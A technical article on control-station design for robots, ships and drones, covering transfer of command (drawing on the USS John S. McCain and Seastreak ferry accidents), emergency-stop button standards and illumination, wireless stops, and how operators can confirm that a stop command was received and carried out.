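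At 5:19 a.m., the captain saw the helmsman struggling to control both steering and speed, so he told a second sailor to control the speed from the lee helm. At 5:20:39, while the crew was making that change, steering control also moved to the lee helm. The sailors involved denied touching anything that could have transferred it, but the system's logs showed no malfunction. The NTSB concluded that someone had probably used the lee helm to take control of the steering by mistake.

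The helmsman had been holding a few degrees of right rudder against the current. The transfer centred the rudder, and the ship began drifting left. When the ship did not respond to the wheel, the helmsman announced a loss of steering.

At that point, the crew had transferred control of the left propeller's throttle to the lee helm, but not the right one's. They soon transferred the right one too, but the two throttles no longer worked as a pair. When an officer ordered the ship to slow down, the lee helmsman slowed only the left propeller, and the right one pushed the ship into a sharper left turn for more than a minute. The captain recalled staring at an indicator that showed the rudders at zero while the ship kept turning.

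Both sailors' screens correctly showed which station controlled the steering. Miller and colleagues describe this indicator as a small box of green text, slightly larger than ordinary word-processor type. ProPublica built a 3D replica of the consoles from manuals and photographs and found the indicator easy to miss. Larger text would have helped, but the helmsman also had little reason to look for a station name, because he thought the steering had failed. A message that appeared when he turned the wheel, such as "Steering is at the lee helm", would probably have been more useful.

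### The misunderstood override button

The helm and aft steering, a station at the rear of the ship, each had a large red override button that transferred steering to that station. Pressing it was the first step in the procedure for a loss of steering. The NTSB concluded, in findings reprinted by PassageMaker, that pressing the button when the steering seemed to fail would have restored control and probably prevented the collision.

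The crew skipped it because of two misunderstandings. According to *The Blame Root Cause* (Paradies, 2019), the helmsman and other sailors thought the button sent the steering to the rear of the ship. The officer of the deck thought it only selected manual mode, which she believed was already active. The helm was in manual mode, but the steering was now at the lee helm and in a computer-assisted mode.

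When aft steering took control at 5:23:01, its console was already set to 33 degrees of left rudder, according to the Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision*, and the rudder immediately swung left. As at Nogales, a setting that had no effect while the station was inactive became a command. Someone on the bridge then pressed the red button there, intending to send control aft, but this returned control to the helm instead. Aft steering regained control at 5:23:27, 31 seconds before the ships collided.

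That sequence comes from Miller and colleagues and from Paradies. Professional Mariner's *NTSB faults Navy oversight, training in fatal McCain collision* reports that nobody pressed the bridge button, although it describes control passing back and forth between the bridge and aft steering. In both versions, the crew did not use the button during the two minutes when it would have helped most.

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the collision was a lack of effective oversight by the Navy, which led to insufficient training and inadequate operating procedures. The written procedures did not explain how to transfer steering or thrust between stations, and the training did not ensure that sailors could do it. Fatigue also played a part, as the 14 people on the bridge had slept an average of 4.9 hours in the previous 24. The NTSB also found that the touch-screen system had made the errors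 that led to the collision more likely.

Paradies considers the accident primarily a design problem and thinks the Navy was wrong to treat it as a training problem. The crew misunderstood the red button, which is good evidence that training mattered, since a crew that knew what the button did could have recovered in seconds. But the first error was a slip that the normal mode would have blocked, and training is less effective against slips. The NTSB recommended changes to both training and design, including written transfer procedures, demonstrated proficiency, recognised design principles for new controls, and computer-assisted steering except in emergencies.

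### Before, during and after a transfer

Even an expert can misread a transfer of control. In January 2013, the ferry Seastreak Wall Street hit a Manhattan pier at about 12 knots, injuring 80 people. Its captain had taught the company's other captains to use the controls. According to the NTSB's *Allision of the Passenger Vessel Seastreak Wall Street with Pier 11* (2014), he had switched to a backup mode earlier in the trip and not switched back. In that mode, the levers changed the engines' speed, but separate buttons controlled whether the propellers pushed forwards or backwards.

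Near the pier, the captain transferred command to a side station and pulled its levers back to brake. The transfer worked, but the propellers were still set to push forwards, so the ferry sped up. He concluded that command had stayed at the centre station, so he went back and tried its levers, without success. He returned to the side station just before the impact.

The captain thought that command had not moved when it had, the opposite mistake to that of the McCain's helmsman, who thought his steering had failed when it had moved to another station. A control can seem unresponsive or faulty because another station is in command, because the mode is unexpected or because something has broken, and an operator with only seconds to act cannot test each possibility. Every station should therefore show, next to the control mode, who is in command.

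The ferry's panel made both hard to read because its rows of identical buttons had identical red lights. Transferring command required the levers at the two stations to match within 10 percent. If they did not, an alarm sounded until the transfer succeeded or 15 seconds had passed, so silence could mean that the transfer had either succeeded or failed. The captain remembered hearing an alert, but investigators could not establish which one it was.

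Together, the accidents suggest what the stations involved should show at each point.

| Stage | What to show | Accident that shows why |
|---|---|---|
| Before | Who commands each function, whether the receiving station is working, and what its controls would order | At Nogales, a lever set for the camera cut off the fuel |
| During | Who has asked for command, who still has it, and how long the request will stay open | On the ferry, the transfer alarm ended the same way after success and failure |
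| After | Who now has command and in which mode, or why the transfer failed | On the McCain, nobody realised that the steering had moved |

A display based only on the transfer software may still show the machine's state incorrectly. In 2023, the crew of the carrier BBC Africa moved steering from one side of the bridge to the centre, and the rudder swung hard to port against the helmsman's actions. The ship then hit a moored vessel. Insurance Journal's *NTSB* (2025) attributes the accident to a failed component in the steering controls, which had passed the crew's tests before departure. A display comparing the new station's order with the rudder's measured position would at least have shown the crew that the fault lay in the machinery and not in who was in command.

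Operators also need room to recover if a transfer goes wrong. The NTSB criticised the ferry's transfer close to the pier and the McCain's change of controls close to other ships. *Helm Transfer*, a boat-control manual, requires the levers at both stations to be in neutral before a transfer, and lets one person transfer command alone only when the engine is in neutral. Most ground robots could similarly halt before any routine transfer, usually with a delay of a few seconds.

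Operators need the same information when control passes to or from autonomous software. The NTSB found that pilots of the border drone did not know what path it would first take after losing its link. One pilot had entered a lost-link altitude at takeoff and never raised it, although the drone had moved to an area that required a higher one. A console could continuously show what the robot would do if the link dropped at that moment.

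A person taking over from the software needs to see the robot's current speed, steering and manoeuvre. Otherwise, a centred joystick might make a moving robot brake sharply, much as the camera lever cut the fuel. This is an extrapolation, since none of these accidents involved a takeover from autonomy.

### Rules for transferring command

The accidents support five rules for robots with more than one control station.

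1. **One station commands each function at a time.** On the McCain, steering and each propeller's thrust could move separately, which left the crew with a half-finished transfer. Designers of simpler robots can avoid this by moving all the functions together.

2. **Every station names the one in command.** A station without command should also respond to any input by showing who has it and how to take it. On the towboat Megan McB, relief pilots did not know that they had to press "station select" to re-engage the throttles, according to Professional Mariner's *Pilot’s lack of familiarity led to fatal towboat capsizing, NTSB says*.

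3. **A routine transfer takes a request and an acceptance.** The controls for giving and taking command should be separate. The Naval Safety Command's *Shipboard Steering Casualties* describes a crew that tried to take control at aft steering, unaware that it had been there since the previous day's checks. Operating the switches sent it to the bridge instead, and the crew needed up to 20 minutes to identify and correct the error.

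4. **The receiving controls must match the robot's current state.** The system can block the transfer until the operator has matched them, or it can ignore their old positions and start from the robot's actual speed and steering. Control engineers call the second method bumpless transfer. It suits joysticks and touch screens better than levers, whose physical position would be misleading until someone moved them.

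5. **A stop works from every station.** A person who sees danger should not have to find out who is in command first. Taking command and stopping are different powers, so a station can have the second without the first. After a reset, only the station in charge should be able to restart the robot.

The first two rules also apply to robots that rank their control stations, as AgiBot's X2 does. The ranking settles conflicts, but command can pass from the app to the remote as soon as someone uses the remote. Unless the app shows this change, its user can't tell why the robot has stopped responding to taps.

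The fifth rule needs adapting for aircraft. Cutting the engine brought down the Nogales drone, so a stop available at every console should make a drone hover or circle. Shutting off its motors in flight should be a separate command with its own safeguards.

### When there is no time to confirm

A confirmation step slows down an urgent takeover. Miller and colleagues explain that the destroyer's designers left the second person's consent out of backup manual mode so that sailors elsewhere could take the steering if an attack destroyed the bridge. The person who must accept may be injured, absent or too busy to answer. The machine also keeps moving during the wait. A robot moving at 1.5 metres per second travels three metres in two seconds, and a ferry at 12 knots travels more than 90 metres in 15 seconds.

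For most ground robots, the fifth rule removes much of this problem, because the urgent need is usually to halt the robot, which requires no transfer of command. If the person in command does not answer a request to hand it over, the robot can stop and then pass command to the person who asked. Stopping first would be a poor solution for a robot on a railway crossing, where someone has to drive it away at once, and worse for an aircraft or a ship.

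A machine with several control stations needs a way for one station to take command without another's consent, but this should be separate from the routine method of transfer. The red button on the USS John S. McCain was a sensible way to do this. However, the ship's backup manual mode also allowed ordinary transfers without consent, and sailors did not know which station would get the steering when they pressed the button. A label such as "Take steering here" would address the confusion about the button, and both the old and the new station should announce the takeover loudly.

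Forced takeovers also carry risks. The bridge and aft steering took control of the McCain's steering from each other three times within 26 seconds. The Naval Safety Command reports that on another ship, a mariner at aft steering mistook a ringing phone for the steering alarm and took control without permission while another vessel was alongside. The bridge regained control within a minute of discovering the loss.

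Delaying a second takeover by a few seconds might reduce repeated takeovers, but it could also lock out the person who has the better view. Voice contact between stations seems safer if someone has set it up beforehand. The matching check should never block an emergency takeover, so the new station has to start from the machine's actual state. Starting that way would have kept the old order for 33 degrees of left rudder from having any effect.

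### Several operators and several robots

When several people share a group of robots, each robot may have a different person in command. *Transparency in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* (Patel, Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2021) reports a study of 18 university students working in pairs. Each pair had eight minutes to move six objects into a goal area, using tablets to direct nine robots. If both people commanded the same robot at once, it followed the most recent command.

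The pairs played once with each of four displays, in random order. One gave no information from the robots. Another labelled the robots and showed the teammate's commands in the camera picture, but only for whatever the tablet was pointing at. A third put panels around the edge of the screen, with icons for robots and objects and a log of the teammate's last three actions. It also let each person reserve an object, which then appeared with a red lock on the other person's tablet. The fourth combined these features.

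Participants rated the combined display highest for understanding what their teammate was doing and intended to do, and the display with no information lowest. They also reported the least effort with the combined display. But their overall trust was highest with the edge panels alone.

These results favour showing teammates' actions, but a comparison with no information at all is a weak test. The ratings also do not measure how often two people commanded the same robot, or whether the displays prevented it. Letting the latest command take priority is particularly risky near people, because one operator can restart a robot that another has just halted. An operator's claim to a robot should therefore block other people's movement commands but not their stop commands, and a stop should override any later movement command.

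## Showing whether a stop button is connected and working

A rule that anyone can stop the robot from any control station only works if every station's stop button is connected to the robot. Many buttons are disconnected some of the time, and an ordinary red mushroom-shaped button looks the same either way.

### How a dead button can look live

If a stop button is permanently wired to its machine, a broken wire normally stops the machine rather than leaving it running with a button that doesn't work. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) writes standards for electrical equipment. Its *Low-voltage switchgear and controlgear* (2026) explains that the contacts inside an emergency stop button are closed while nobody is pressing it, which allows the machine to run. Pressing the button opens the contacts, and they stay open until someone resets it. A broken wire interrupts the circuit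 in the same way as a press.

If a robot has to keep working after someone unplugs its pendant, the control system must bypass the missing stop-button contacts, and the button on the unplugged pendant then does nothing. Interactive Training Systems' *Emergency Stop Devices*, a training page for factory workers, warns that the pendant's stop works only while the pendant is plugged in and has power.

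Wireless stations and phone apps can fail in more ways, and some failures are much more dangerous than others.

| What has happened | Does the robot halt by itself? |
|---|---|
| Someone has unplugged the pendant | Only if the robot cannot run without it |
| A wireless station is off, out of range or has a flat battery | Yes, in a well-designed system, if that station was controlling the robot. Possibly not, if the robot was running under its own program or another station |
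| A wireless station is paired with another machine | No, and pressing the button stops the wrong machine |
| A phone app has lost its connection | Depends on the robot's software |

When a station loses contact with the robot it is controlling, its stop button no longer works, but the robot should soon stop. A spare station lying on a bench while the robot works autonomously is more dangerous. Its battery may have died days ago, and nobody will notice until someone grabs the station in an emergency. A station paired with the wrong robot is even harder to detect, because a "connected" light on it would still be accurate.

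### Lights, covers and storage

ISO 13850 addresses this confusion directly. Bastiaans, van Leeuwen and Nagtegaal, in *Cableless control of machinery*, a guideline from the Dutch technology industry association FME, reprint the relevant clauses. Wherever a detachable or wireless station has an emergency stop, the machine must also have at least one that is permanently available, for example in a fixed position. All the emergency stops on a portable station must be active while it controls the machine. The designer must also use at least one of three measures to keep people from confusing active and inactive buttons:

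- The button changes colour by lighting up when it is active.
- A cover moves over the button automatically when it is inactive. Where this isn't practicable, a cover that people apply by hand is acceptable if it stays attached to the station.
- The station has a proper storage place.

The machine's instructions must state which measure the designer chose and explain how it works.

Storage is probably the weakest of these, because somebody has to put the station away every time. A manual cover has the same weakness, and someone can also leave it over a live button. Storage can also hide the button people need. KUKA's (2015) manual for the Sunrise Cabinet robot controller identifies the button on the pendant as the robot's emergency stop device. If a holder hides that button, KUKA requires an external one that people can reach at all times, but does not supply it with the robot.

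A light can show whether a stop button is connected and working without anyone having to remember anything. But people will rely on the light, so if it shows the wrong state, it may be worse than having no light.

### IFA's position on false lights

The most detailed guidance on these lights is IFA's *Use of illumination to differentiate between active and inactive emergency stop devices* (2019). IFA is the research institute of the German accident insurers. It distinguishes two faults:

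- **A dead button looks live.** The light is on, but the button is switched off or has failed. Someone presses it and nothing happens.
- **A live button looks dead.** The light is off, but the button would work. Someone may therefore not press it.

IFA starts from guidance by Europe's notified bodies, which check machines against European law. They consider a lit button that doesn't work a critical fault and an unlit button that does work "a minor hazard". This makes sense for a worker with a hand-held station, who will waste time on a falsely lit button but may go straight to another button if the light is off. Either fault can delay a stop, so the notified bodies conclude that detecting a faulty light is itself a safety matter.

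IFA accepts this ranking only for hand-held stations, which it assumes supplement the fixed emergency stops and mainly serve their operators. For a button in a fixed position, IFA treats both faults as equally serious. It does not explain why, but bystanders also depend on fixed buttons, and someone who ignores a working one may have no other within reach.

How well the system must monitor the light depends on the emergency stop's Performance Level. The standard ISO 13849-1 defines these levels, which rate how reliably a safety function works, from a (lowest) to e (highest). Each level covers a range of average probabilities, per hour, of a dangerous failure, meaning one that would prevent the function from working when needed. The range is 100 to 300 such failures per 100 million hours for level c, 10 to 100 for level d, and 1 to 10 for level e. The rating also depends on the circuit's design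 and how well the circuit detects its own faults.

Doosan Robotics' *Safety-rated Stop Function*, for example, rates its robot's emergency stop at level e, with 2.87 × 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour, or about one every 4,000 years of continuous operation, averaged over many robots. It rates the protective stop at level d, with 3.92 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, or about one every 290 years.

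According to IFA, the light's monitoring must have the same performance level as the emergency stop, with one exception. On a hand-held station, the monitoring that detects when an active button appears inactive may be one level lower, but never below level c.

| Level of the emergency stop | Monitoring for a dead button that looks live | Monitoring for a live button that looks dead, hand-held | Monitoring for a live button that looks dead, fixed |
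|---|---|---|---|
| c | c | c | c |
| d | d | c | d |
| e | e | d | e |

If the monitoring detects a faulty light, the system must trigger the emergency stop without creating other hazards. A failed LED can therefore halt production, but otherwise the robot would keep moving while people had false information about how to stop it.

IFA also specifies where the light must be visible from. In hand-held use, it must be bright enough at up to 1 metre and from angles of up to 90 degrees to either side of the front. In fixed use, it must be bright enough at up to 5 metres from the same angles, at a mounting height of 0.6 to 1.7 metres. A hand-held station that people also use in a fixed position must meet the requirements for fixed use, unless there is a separate fixed emergency stop right beside it.

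The lit button must be as easy to see as an ordinary red one, even in poor conditions such as direct sunlight. Direct sunlight is dozens of times brighter than the roughly 1,500 lux IFA cites for normal workplace lighting. The button must keep its brightness for 20 years of operation at the highest permitted temperature, or the system must monitor the brightness. Designers must also allow for clear plastic turning cloudy.

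By IFA's reasoning, a lit stop button on a delivery robot's body should meet the fixed requirements, because passers-by are the people most likely to need it. IFA does not itself discuss robots in public places.

### The rule that an active button stays red

The IEC's general standard for machine wiring, IEC 60204-1, requires an active emergency stop button to stay red whether or not its light is on. This makes it hard to choose a colour for the button's plastic.

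A red button with a red light inside always complies with the rule, but it looks like a working emergency stop even when it is inactive. IDEC's *Illuminated emergency stop switches on teaching pendants* (2024) acknowledges that it is harder to tell whether a button is lit when its body is already red. IDEC, which makes these switches, sells one version with a red body and another with a white body that turns red when lit. Georg Schlegel makes a similar button, described in IEN Europe's *Illuminated Emergency-Stop Button*, that is red when connected and translucent grey when not.

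The white or grey body makes an inactive button much easier to recognise, but if the light fails while the button is active, the button is no longer red, which breaks the colour rule. IFA concludes that a light that provides the red colour is a safety function and needs safety-grade engineering. It notes that the notified bodies called this fault minor without taking the colour rule into account.

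Stopping the machine when the button's light fails largely resolves the conflict. The button may briefly be grey while still active, but the machine will not keep running. A pale body with a monitored light therefore seems better than a red body for a station that people often disconnect. For a button that is always connected, red plastic is simpler and has no light to fail.

The 2026 edition of the IEC standard for emergency stop buttons adds binding requirements for buttons that use light to show whether they are active. In late 2024, IDEC described illuminated stops on pendants as still relatively rare, so many operators have probably never seen one.

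An indicator light may correctly show that a stop button is connected without testing whether the button's contacts will open when someone presses it. Pressing each button before work starts and checking that the robot cannot move tests more of the stop system. In Control Design's *What are the different acceptable types of e-stop devices?* (2024), the risk specialist Rebecca Stephenson recommends routine testing for every type of emergency stop.

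### What IEC 62745 requires of wireless control

IEC 62745 (2017), the main standard for wireless stations, covers both the station a person holds and the receiver on the machine. Every message must carry an address code or similar protection so that it affects only the intended machine. This protection must resist accidental changes, and the IEC notes that factory-set codes are more robust than ones users can alter. Each safety-related stop must reach at least Performance Level c, and no single fault may disable it.

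If the receiver gets no valid message for a set period, which should not exceed half a second, it must stop the machine. When contact returns, nothing may start moving by itself. The receiver must first get a neutral message, one that commands no hazardous motion. An operator who was holding the joystick forward when the link dropped therefore has to release it and push again.

The IEC requires a wireless station to show when it is transmitting, but says only that an indication that the machine is receiving "can also be useful". A station that is out of range could therefore correctly show that it is transmitting while its stop button does nothing. A draft second edition, on which voting closed in February 2026, would require the transmission light to stay on until transmission ends, but would still leave the receiving indicator optional.

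IEC 60204-1, in the passages that Bastiaans and colleagues reprint, goes further by requiring the system to monitor whether the wireless station can still control the machine and to show the result clearly. It also requires a warning before control is lost, for example when the signal weakens or the battery runs low. This gives the operator time to move closer or fetch another station.

A station can show whether its stop button is connected and working only if the robot sends replies, because a one-way transmitter cannot detect whether its messages arrive. Any light that means "this stop button is live" should therefore depend on recent replies from the robot's safety controller, and the station should turn the light off automatically when the replies stop.

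### Should a wireless stop look like an emergency stop?

A red stop button on a yellow background suggests to almost anyone that it will work. Engineers have disagreed about whether a wireless stop station can be relied on to do so.

Peter Still, a member of the team that maintains IEC 60204-1, defended in Hoist Magazine a rule then in the standard that required a clearly identifiable stop on every wireless station but prohibited marking it as an emergency stop. His main concern was that an untrained person who sees an emergency developing might find a wireless station lying beside a machine. Not knowing whether the station is active or which machine it belongs to, that person may waste vital seconds pressing a button that does nothing. Still argued that the marking adds little for trained operators, who already know which button to press, and may mislead everyone else.

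Still also pointed out that a battery can fail and that an operator can drop the station out of reach. Resetting a portable station is also a problem because it may have been anywhere when somebody pressed it, whereas someone who resets a fixed button is standing where the emergency occurred and can check that the danger has passed.

Some people objected that untrained bystanders should not stop machines, because a sudden stop could be dangerous, but Still replied that a machine with this problem has a fundamental design fault. This agrees with ISO's rule that nobody should have to consider the consequences before pressing the button.

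Others consider wireless emergency stops acceptable. Control Design's *Standards guide the use of e-stops* includes an answer that allows them if they comply with a list of standards, including IEC 62745. A wireless stop is useful to someone working inside a robot's reach, who may be unable to get to a button on the wall.

The 2017 standard permits both approaches but gives them different names and colours.

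| | General safe stop | Emergency stop |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | Preferably black, or red without a yellow background | Red with a yellow background |
| When it must work | While the wireless system controls the machine | At all times |
| Effect on the receiver | Switches off all the safety-related stop outputs | The same |

If several stations are communicating with one machine and someone disables a station that has an emergency stop, the machine must stop. Otherwise, a button that people rely on could stop working without anyone noticing. ISO requires one or more additional fixed reset buttons on or around the machine unless people can observe the whole area that the emergency stop covers. This requirement answers Still's objection about resets fairly well.

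His point about the bystander still holds for a robot that can run without its wireless station. An illuminated button would help, since it is grey when unlit and does not look like an emergency stop, but any yellow surround would still be visible. It is reasonable to use red and yellow only if the robot cannot move unless that button is live. A robot that works alone all day should have its emergency stop on its body, and an optional remote can have a black stop button. Under the draft second edition, a wireless emergency stop must not be a machine's only one, so the remote would be an addition in any case.

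### Why a touchscreen does not qualify

An emergency stop button must have direct opening action, which means that pressing the button forces the contacts apart through rigid parts. A firm press therefore opens the circuit even if a spring has broken. The button must also latch when pressed.

A touchscreen has no contacts to force apart. It detects a finger, and software must then interpret the touch and send a command. In Control Design's 2024 article, three specialists from the sensor maker Sick say this is why standards do not permit a touchscreen as an emergency stop device. They add that a touchscreen cannot guarantee constant availability, because it may lose power or someone may reprogram it. Stephenson is less categorical and says that touchscreen stops may be technically feasible, with compliance depending on factors such as reliability and ease of use. The Sick specialists are more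 convincing because they identify a mechanical requirement that better software can't meet.

A touchscreen can still provide another way to stop a robot. Luiz Shida of IDEC suggests in the same article that a remote function could supplement a proper emergency stop but not replace it. Bastiaans and colleagues allow an ordinary phone or tablet to command a controlled stop without extra measures. They would let it reset the machine or set its operating mode only if the system verifies the signal, and an emergency stop also requires added hardware. IDEC sells a holder that surrounds a tablet with physical safety switches, including an illuminated emergency stop.

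An app's button should therefore be labelled "Stop", not "Emergency stop", and should not use the red and yellow of a real emergency stop button. When the connection fails, the app should display something like "Not connected. Use the red button on the robot's back." The on-screen button should probably stay enabled, because a weak connection may recover and another tap might get through. The app could also keep trying to send the command while showing this message. Such a message might have helped the worker in Cupertino, if a lost connection was the problem there and the robot had a physical stop button.

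### Marking which machines a button stops

A working stop button can still stop less than the person pressing it expects. KUKA warns that the company installing a robot must connect any potentially hazardous tools to the emergency stop circuit. Otherwise, the arm could halt while a cutter attached to it kept spinning. Interactive Training Systems tells factory workers that their emergency stop buttons do not remove power from all equipment.

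The simplest solution is for every button in a room to stop everything nearby, so nobody needs to work out which one to press.

Where buttons must have different spans of control, ISO requires users to be able to identify what each one stops. This requirement can conflict with advice to keep markings to a minimum. The sensor maker Leuze advises against labelling an emergency stop with text and recommends the standard symbol where a marking is necessary. The Sick specialists rule out both text and symbols, on the button and on its background. Shida explains that people should not spend time deciphering markings in an emergency.

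Information about what a stop button controls can go around the button instead of on it. A button on a robot's body clearly belongs to that robot. For a button on a wall, a coloured outline on the floor could mark the area it stops and match a coloured panel around the button's yellow background, and a nearby map could show the area in more detail. People can learn this arrangement in advance, so they don't have to consult it in an emergency. The map should also show any equipment that keeps moving after a stop.

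Colour also distinguishes emergency stops from ordinary ones. According to Pilz's *What colour must an area stop pushbutton be?*, a button for stopping one area should preferably be black, grey or white and must never have the colour of an emergency stop. Otherwise someone might press it expecting the full emergency function.

Permanent signs become wrong when people rearrange the equipment. Pilz's *E-STOP pushbutton PITestop* describes stop buttons for modular factories. The control system can activate these buttons electrically, and they light up when active. The light shows that a button works, but not which of the connected modules it will stop. A changing installation therefore needs a map that updates when someone adds or removes a module.

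When a portable station can connect to different robots, its location doesn't show which one it is paired with. Its screen should show the paired robot's name in large text, and the same name should be on the robot's body. Names are easy to mix up in a fleet of identical machines, so an "Identify" button could also make the paired robot flash its lights. The operator could press it before starting work and each time after the pairing changes.

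In an emergency, even a clear name takes time to read. For slow ground robots, it may be better for the station's stop button to halt every robot in the area, since stopping a few extra robots usually causes only a short delay. The restart procedure should then require someone to check each robot before it moves again. A shared stop would be a poor choice for drones, or for robots that could block an escape route when they stop, so their stations need to make the selected machine unmistakable before anyone has to press the button.

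## Confirming that a stop command was received and carried out

An operator who presses a live, correctly paired stop button still has to find out whether it worked. Someone standing beside a bolted-down arm can usually see whether it stopped. Someone stopping a delivery robot two streets away, or a drone behind a building, depends on the control station, which may record only that it sent the command.

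### From press to standstill

A stop command sent over a link passes through seven steps, and each leaves different evidence.

| Step | Evidence | What the operator should see |
|---|---|---|
| Pressed | The station detects the button's contacts or a touch on the screen | The button latches, or the screen immediately shows "Stop pressed" |
| Sent | The station's radio has transmitted the command | "Sending stop" |
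| Received | The robot's reply carries the number of that particular command | "Robot has received the stop" |
| Accepted | The reply shows that the robot will act on the command, or why it won't | "Stop accepted", or the reason for the refusal |
| Braking | Sensors measure a falling speed | "Stopping", with the current speed |
| Motion ended | Sensors measure no movement for a set time | "Not moving" |
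| Stop held | The safety controller reports that it is blocking motion until a reset | "Stopped. Reset before resuming" |

The station can show that the operator pressed stop and that the command was sent, even when the link is down. Confirming that the robot received and accepted the command requires a reply from the robot, and confirming braking and every later stage requires a measurement. A lack of motion doesn't prove that the stop took effect, because the robot may be jammed against a wall.

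A quick stop takes less than a second, which is too short for anyone to read seven messages, so the screen needs to show only the latest step and, if the stop does not complete, what is missing. An operator who sees "Stop sent, no reply" has reason to try another stop device. If the screen shows "Stop accepted, still moving at 1.2 m/s", resending the command will probably achieve nothing, so the operator has reason to get people out of the way and cut the power by another route.

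### The relief-valve light at Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened to let off pressure, as it should have, and then failed to close. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, a light in the control room showed only that the valve had been sent a signal to close. The operators relied on the light and thought the valve had closed.

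The light correctly showed the status of the command, but the operators needed the measured state of the valve, which was different. A robot app that displays "Stopped" as soon as it has sent a stop command has the same flaw.

The light was only one of several causes. The operators overlooked other signs of the leak, and they cut the flow of emergency cooling water from 1,000 gallons per minute to less than 100 because they feared overfilling the system. The commission found that if they had left that flow alone, the reactor core would not have been damaged, even with the valve stuck open.

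But the light probably also discouraged the operators from closing the block valve, a second valve that could shut off the leak. When a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in 1977, operators closed the block valve after about 20 minutes. Operators who believe the relief valve has closed have little reason to close the block valve. A false "Stopped" message can likewise keep someone from pressing a second stop button.

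Malone, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (1980), in *Human Factors Evaluation of Control Room Design and Operator Performance*, found a related problem in the plant's written procedures, which seldom described how the system should respond to a control action. A robot's instructions could easily include the expected response, for example: "After you press Stop, the speed should reach zero within one second. If it doesn't, use the button on the robot."

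### What "accepted" means on a drone

Many drones and their ground stations communicate through MAVLink, an open set of message formats and rules. According to MAVLink's *Command Protocol*, a drone answers each command with an acknowledgment that contains a result, such as accepted, in progress, failed or one of several kinds of rejection. If no answer arrives, the ground station resends the command, up to a set number of times.

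"Accepted" means the command is valid and the drone will attempt it, not that the drone has completed it. For commands that take a while, a drone can report progress as a percentage and then send a final result. But for most commands the drone replies only with "accepted", so the operator may get no further message about the command itself.

MAVLink's documents are inconsistent on this point. In its list of standard messages, the same result means that the command is valid "and was executed". PX4, a widely used autopilot program, has the same ambiguity. Its *VehicleCommandAck (UORB message)* describes the message as acknowledging that the vehicle received a command, but labels the result "ACCEPTED and EXECUTED". A programmer who had read only those labels could reasonably make a ground station display "Stopped" too early, so it is safer to assume that the result does not confirm execution.

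The ground station has to use other messages to find out whether the drone has stopped. MAVLink's position messages include the drone's estimated speed along three axes and the time since its computer started. If a drone accepts a command to hover and its reported speed then stays near zero, that is good evidence that the command worked.

Cancelling a command is less certain. A drone that does not support cancellation may keep sending progress updates until it finishes the command, so the operator would see the progress bar keep rising after pressing "Cancel".

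### Cancelling a task in ROS 2

ROS 2 is an open-source toolkit for building robot software. Programs built with it handle long tasks, such as driving to a room, as "actions". One program, the client, sends a goal to another, the server, which carries it out. An app's "Stop" button may work by sending the server a request to cancel the goal.

*Actions* (Biggs, Perron and Loretz, 2019) distinguishes between two states, CANCELING and CANCELED. CANCELING means that the server has accepted the cancel request and will try to cancel the goal, perhaps after some cleaning up. CANCELED means that the server has finished canceling it. The immediate reply to a cancel request lists only the goals that have entered CANCELING, so the client has to get the final outcome separately.

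Programmers can easily mistake an accepted cancel request for a completed stop. In *'Goal failed to cancel' in ROS 2 Rolling*, a question on a ROS help site, the user's program prints "Goal successfully canceled" as soon as the list of goals being canceled contains a goal, when the robot could still be moving.

The server may also reject the cancel request. Servers do not have to support cancellation, and according to ROS's *rclpy.action.server module*, the Python version rejects every cancel request by default. Unless the programmer has changed that default, a "Stop" button that relies on cancellation does nothing, but the reply reports the rejection, so the app can display it.

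Even a CANCELED status means only that the server's code has marked the goal as ended. If that code never commands zero speed and the motor controller keeps following the last speed it received, the robot can keep driving. Cancellation is therefore a reasonable way to abandon a delivery, but a stop button should command a halt directly and then check the measured speed.

### The check-in on Boston Dynamics' Spot

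Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, has a software stop that works the other way round. The robot's motors may have power only while every registered stop program keeps giving permission. Boston Dynamics' *E-Stop Service* describes the process:

1. A program sets up a list of the stop programs the robot should expect, with a timeout for each.
2. Each stop program registers with the robot.
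3. The robot sends each one a number, called a challenge. The program's next check-in must contain that number with all its binary digits reversed, which shows that the program is responding to the robot and not just repeating an old message.
4. Each check-in also carries a stop level. NONE permits motor power, CUT removes it at once, and SETTLE_THEN_CUT makes the robot try to stop and sit down first.
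5. If a program sends a stop level or fails to check in before its timeout, the robot cuts motor power.

In Boston Dynamics' published source code (2023), the stop program checks in with the robot three times per timeout by default. When someone presses stop, the program immediately sends a check-in with the stop level, and every later check-in repeats that level. If the first message is lost, the robot stops when a later one gets through or, if none does, when its timer runs out.

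A successful reply confirms that the robot received the check-in, but not that its legs have stopped moving. A separate query returns whether a stop is in force, but it would also return yes while the robot was still sitting down after a SETTLE_THEN_CUT command. To check whether the robot has physically stopped, a station can use its state reports, which include motor power and body velocity, according to Boston Dynamics' *Robot Services*.

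The protection also depends heavily on the settings. The required stop program may have a timeout of up to 65,530 seconds, more than 18 hours. Since software version 3.3, Spot can operate without this service. An operator therefore needs to see whether a timeout is in force and how long it is.

### What silence means

Suppose a station sends one stop command over a link that loses 10% of messages in each direction, at random. Out of 1,000 such commands, 100 never reach the robot. The other 900 do, but 90 of the robot's replies go missing. The operator sees an acknowledgment 810 times and silence 190 times. The robot received the command in 90 of those 190 silent cases:

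(0.9 × 0.1) / (1 − 0.9 × 0.9) = 0.09 / 0.19 ≈ 47%.

When no acknowledgment arrives, the operator can infer almost nothing about whether the robot received the stop command. The accurate message is "Stop not confirmed", because "Stop failed" would be wrong nearly half the time and "Stopped" would be wrong slightly more often.

Sending the command again greatly improves the chance that it arrives. The probability that three attempts all fail to reach the robot is 0.1³, or 0.1%. The station would receive no acknowledgment of any of the three in about 0.7% of cases. In about 85% of those, the robot would have received at least one command, so silence after several attempts looks reassuring.

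But this assumes that losses are independent, and often they are not. A robot that has driven behind a steel door, for example, may miss every message. If there was a 1% chance beforehand that the link was completely dead, three unanswered commands raise that chance to about 60%, and the probability that the robot received any of them is only about 35%. An operator should therefore treat several unanswered commands in a row as a sign that the link is broken.

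A robot may also go silent because the stop succeeded. Boston Dynamics' *Keepalive Service*, a newer way to configure what Spot does when it loses contact, includes an option to switch off the motors and the robot's computers immediately. Once the computers are off, Spot cannot send a confirmation.

### Why more acknowledgments cannot settle it

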